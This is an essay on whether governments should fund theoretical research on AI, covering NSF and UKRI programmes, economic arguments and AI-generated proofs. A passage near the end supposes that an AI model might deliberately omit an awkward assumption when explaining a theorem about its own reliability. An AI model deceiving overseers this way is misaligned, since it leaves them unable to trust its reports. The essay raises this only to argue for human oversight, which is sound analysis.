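Britain has favoured fewer, larger grants. UKRI, which distributes most British research funding, invited universities to form hubs to study the "how" and "why" of modern AI. Its call, *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, excluded projects that merely apply existing methods. The winning hubs, led from Oxford, Lancaster and Bristol, concentrate on geometry, probability and information theory respectively.

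A later UKRI call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, offered up to £40 million over six years for a single laboratory, with most of the money dependent on a review in early 2027. In June 2026 UKRI launched two laboratories, led by University College London and Oxford. The press release *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*, published on WebWire, says one will build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware and the other will look for ways to train AI without vast central computing facilities. A laboratory could achieve either aim without proving a theorem, so "fundamental" research includes more than theory.

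The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. This includes work in complexity theory and learning theory as well as experiments. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to it.

| Programme | Total money | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Mathematical Foundations of AI | up to $8.5 million a year | up to 15 team grants per round |
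| NSF and Simons, deep learning theory | about $20 million | two five-year collaborations |
| UKRI hubs | up to £20 million | three five-year hubs |
| UKRI fundamental AI labs | £60 million | two laboratories |
| Alignment Project | £15 million at its 2025 launch, later £27 million | grants of up to about £1 million |

### The argument in five premises

The funders' calls state most of the case, and economists supply the fourth premise:

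1. Gaps in understanding will limit progress in AI.
2. More computing power and experiments cannot close those gaps alone.
3. Theory can help to close them.
4. Companies will spend too little on theory, because everyone can use the results.
5. The benefits include safer and more trustworthy systems.

In May 2024 NSF wrote that gaps in theory would "soon" limit advances. This forecast has held up poorly for AI's capabilities. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees accepted at least one AI solution for each of seven problems. The systems were all publicly available by late May 2026, and a solution cost tens to hundreds of dollars. Most of the gaps on NSF's list are still open, so AI improved a great deal without the missing theory.

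The premise is more plausible if "progress" includes reliability. Shafto admitted in July 2026 that nobody can guarantee or even predict performance in deployment, and two years of larger models had not closed that gap. But this supports funding work on reliability in particular, whereas NSF's call covers almost any mathematics of AI.

### Computing power and the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision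 followed a similar path.

Sutton's essay argues against relying on knowledge about the task, such as rules about which chess positions are strong. People often read it as an argument against theory, but a theory of learning is knowledge about the method. μP, for instance, contains nothing about language, but it makes extra computing power more productive. Sutton wanted researchers to look for better general methods.

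His lesson does count against one of the benefits NSF hopes for, "better integration of domain-specific constraints", because building such constraints into a model is close to what he warned against.

Under the second premise, experiments also count as just more computing power. Yet experiments corrected the early advice on model size and revealed the edge of stability before theorists explained it. The word "alone" therefore makes the premise easy to accept, but it also makes the premise support paying for careful experiments as much as for theorems.

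### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, argued for a better understanding of machine learning in December 2017, when he accepted a prize at the field's largest conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He said machine learning had become alchemy. He meant this partly as praise, since alchemists contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that influence health care and public debate.

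One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing between a network's layers. It speeds up training, and engineers used it almost everywhere. The usual explanation was that it stops the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting as the earlier layers change. Rahimi complained that nobody had established this. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs shifted more than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with normal batch normalisation.

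Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers usually build things before anyone can explain them, and that the steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He also thought it was dangerous to demand theory first. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade, partly because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution.

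The case of batch normalisation partly supports each of them. Rahimi was right that the field had accepted an untested explanation, but the technique worked even though the explanation was false. He had asked for simple experiments as well as theorems, and an experiment refuted the explanation.

### What the steam engine shows

Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. In its modern form, Carnot's result limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

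maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit on efficiency for steam at 150°C and a condenser at 30°C is 1 − 303/423, or about 28 per cent. Better workmanship cannot take an engine past this limit, but hotter steam raises it. Later engineers, including Rudolf Diesel, used this theory to design better engines.

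The history of the steam engine is good evidence that a technology can succeed for a century without a theory and still benefit from one later, but weak evidence that neural networks will have an equally simple theory. Carnot's limit on an engine's efficiency depends on two temperatures, whereas a network's behaviour depends on a huge body of data that nobody knows how to summarise.

The history of steam is weaker still as an argument for public funding of theory. Carnot was a military engineer who published his book himself, and James Joule, who measured how much heat work produces, came from a family of brewers and paid for his own experiments. The US Treasury did fund steam research in the 1830s, but it paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why steamboat boilers exploded. Historians often call this the first federal research grant. The institute tested boilers and materials,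 and Congress eventually passed laws requiring inspections. If steam is the model, governments should pay for tests and inspection at least as readily as for theory.

### Do companies underinvest?

The economic argument comes from Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on basic research and Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on invention. Suppose a theorem would cost $1 million to discover and would save each of 20 companies $200,000. The total benefit is $4 million, but any company that paid for the research alone would lose money, so each waits for another to pay. The theorem is also difficult to sell, because buyers cannot judge it without seeing it and have no need to pay once they have. Basic research is risky too, and its uses may appear in industries unrelated to the original company's business. Nelson and Arrow concluded that markets will supply too little basic research.

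The example works only if each company's share of the benefit is small. A company that spends $500 million on a training run saves $5 million from a method that makes the run 1 per cent cheaper, which is more than three of NSF's largest awards. Such a company has good reason to hire theorists, and large companies do. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper that tested μP on GPT-3 and the papers on why models hallucinate. DeepMind produced the Chinchilla scaling law, Google trained VaultGemma, and two of the four inventors of differential privacy worked at Microsoft.

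Companies also give some theory away, so governments are not its only source. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten AI-generated results and mentioned free access to the company's best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. But OpenAI tests its models on open problems, and the subjects of these results, such as geometry and coding theory, have little to do with whether those models are reliable.

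Companies can also keep useful results to themselves, as Meta has done with MetaP. Secrecy gives the company a reason to invest, but leaves everyone else to repeat the work. The public-goods argument is therefore now more persuasive as a case for open results, and for research on questions no company wants answered, than as a claim that total spending is too low. UKRI reflects this in its call for a laboratory, asking for openness and for research that commercial laboratories avoid because it is risky or early-stage.

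Public researchers, however, have far less computing power than large technology companies. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reports that Britain recognises it cannot compete with them on cash and computing. The original funding call offered 2 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to 228 processors running day and night. Google used 2,048 chips for VaultGemma, a small model. The chips are different, but the comparison suggests a theorist in a public laboratory will often need a company's help to test a theory on the largest models.

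The argument from public goods is also difficult for national funders to use. A theorem published in London is just as useful in California, so the argument favours sharing the cost between countries. UKRI instead writes about securing Britain's stake in the next generation of AI. A grant is more likely to give the country an advantage through the people it trains than through its theorems, although those people can move abroad.

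### Safety as a public benefit

The fifth premise has a stronger economic basis than the fourth. If an AI system harms people who are not its developer's customers, the developer may bear only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent it even if it could keep every commercial benefit of the research. Governments could also make developers liable or require independent tests, and either would give companies a reason to pay for better guarantees. But courts and inspectors would still need methods that were not chosen by the companies, and public research can supply those.

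Better theory does not always make AI safer. The benefits NSF expects include methods that need less data and computing power. Such methods help developers build more capable systems sooner, whether or not anyone can control those systems. μP has this effect. Differential privacy and robustness certificates are easier to justify on safety grounds, because each limits a particular kind of harm. A funder who relies on the fifth premise should therefore ask which failure a project would prevent and who would use the result.

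### AI as a producer of theory

On 6 October 2026, three days before NSF's last deadline, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its main construction bizarre.

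*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without sleeping.

These results raise an objection to the funders' third premise. Even if theory can close the gaps, a model may soon produce that theory for a few hundred dollars, so why should a government pay a team $567,000 and wait three years for it?

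AI has already produced results in learning theory. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, raised the question of whether maximum likelihood always improves, on average, with more data. This standard statistical method chooses the settings under which the observed data would have been most probable. More data can make other methods worse. In linear regression, for example, double descent can raise the test error as the number of examples approaches the number of features.

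Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, answered the question for several common families of distributions. Consider an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with an unknown width. Maximum likelihood estimates the width from n measurements, and we score the estimate by its excess loss, the average extra surprise at a new measurement compared with knowing the true width. The formula for this case gives:

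| Measurements | Average excess loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.03 |

Such values are easy to calculate one at a time. The theorem proves that the loss does not rise at any sample size, and it also covers bell curves in many dimensions. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro derived every result in the paper. Sellke and Yin prompted the model to continue, checked its proofs and wrote them up, but suggested no proof strategies.

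This is learning theory, but it concerns a century-old method and assumes that the model has the right form for the data. OpenAI's October release adds little about modern networks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, two of them close to machine learning. One concerns sampling from a broad class of probability distributions, and the other concerns how many examples a learner with limited memory needs. No heading in the list mentions neural networks. The collection also warns that some results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

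A likely reason is that the theory of deep learning has few well-known conjectures that a prover can settle. Unlike the question about maximum likelihood, "Why do large networks generalise?" is too imprecise to prove or refute, and researchers disagree about what would count as an answer. Much of the work is finding the right statement to prove, often with the help of experiments.

### Choosing the questions

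People who defend human theorists often reply that someone has to choose the questions. Case studies of Bolzano, an open-source AI system for mathematical research, support this view. *Bolzano* (2026) notes that even picking the right problem is a substantial human contribution. Six months later, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, ran the system on about 3,800 open problems from published papers, without guidance on individual problems. It solved about 200, or roughly 5 per cent. People had written the papers that posed the problems, but nobody had to pick the promising ones any more.

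The essay *Math after AI* (2026) warns against expecting AI to remain incapable of posing problems or building theories. For a funder whose grants last three years, it seems safer to assume that AI will gain these abilities, since the 372 results came less than a year after Sellke and Yin's paper. The human role in choosing questions is a good reason to keep theorists involved today, but a poor justification for a long programme.

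A more durable version of the reply is that what the public wants from AI partly determines which questions about it matter. For example, a hospital might need a bound on average errors or on errors for each group of patients. An AI system could suggest both, but the people affected have a claim to choose between them. Making that choice requires some people who understand the mathematics and do not work for the developer.

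### Understanding the answers

Tao argues that mathematicians shouldn't aim just to solve as many problems as possible, because that rewards wrong proofs. Requiring verification still allows correct proofs that nobody understands. He ends up with a goal in five stages: people or machines find a proof, verify it, and explain it clearly; other mathematicians absorb and accept it; and it enters the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so proofs pile up before the later ones. He concludes that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

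How far this applies to AI theory depends on what a theorem is for. Someone who wants a guarantee needs to understand the specification and the assumptions but not the machine-checked proof, so Tao's standard would be too strict for that purpose. But a theorem meant to explain why networks generalise doesn't do so if nobody can follow it.

Some evidence suggests that AI proofs are unusually hard to absorb. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that when language models re-proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, their proofs were more likely to differ from the human ones where the proofs were more complex. Tao adds that AI writing often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, which show the reader where to slow down.

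People can sometimes still catch up with AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. AI can also explain its own work. Moshkovitz asked a model for two key properties of the new construction, and it assembled the answer from statements scattered across the paper.

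Explanations from AI are less reassuring when they concern AI safety. A model explaining a theorem about its own reliability could leave out an awkward assumption by mistake or, in the worst case, on purpose. A proof checker would catch an invalid step but not an assumption that fails in practice. Oversight therefore needs people who can read a theorem about AI and recognise when it does not apply. This is the best remaining reason to pay human theorists, and it holds even if machines find every proof.

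It also changes what the money should buy. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics entries on the main preprint server in the first eight months of 2026, 33.5 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect checking, selection and attention to become the scarce resources. Tao notes that referees do much of this work unpaid and with little credit. Nelson's argument applies well to such work, because a company can get publicity from a proof but gains little from a clear textbook chapter that its rivals can also read.

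### Who will become a theorist?

These arguments assume that young researchers still want to work in academic mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and published the results in October 2026. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and only 9 per cent said they had become more likely. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, points out that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, and takes the survey as a sign of a dying field.

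The data do not fully support that reading. As Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes, participation was voluntary and the sample is not representative. Worried people may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered mathematics in general, and some of those who leave pure mathematics might choose the theory of AI instead. But almost all the answers came before OpenAI's October release, so the mood may have worsened since.

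Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to the functions of mathematics, such as maintaining standards of proof. A funder can protect those functions without preserving every existing job. But if funders want people who can judge AI-written theory, those people need a way to acquire that judgement. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* observes that doctoral students have traditionally gained it by struggling with technical arguments for years, and that AI tools now let them skip the struggle.

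Some new funding addresses this problem. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced a gift for a laboratory that will study how AI could change both research and doctoral training. NSF already requires its teams to involve students or postdoctoral researchers, but its call dates from 2024, and NSF judges proposals mainly by their mathematical contributions. A new call could also reward teams for explaining machine-made theorems and testing the theorems' assumptions on real systems.
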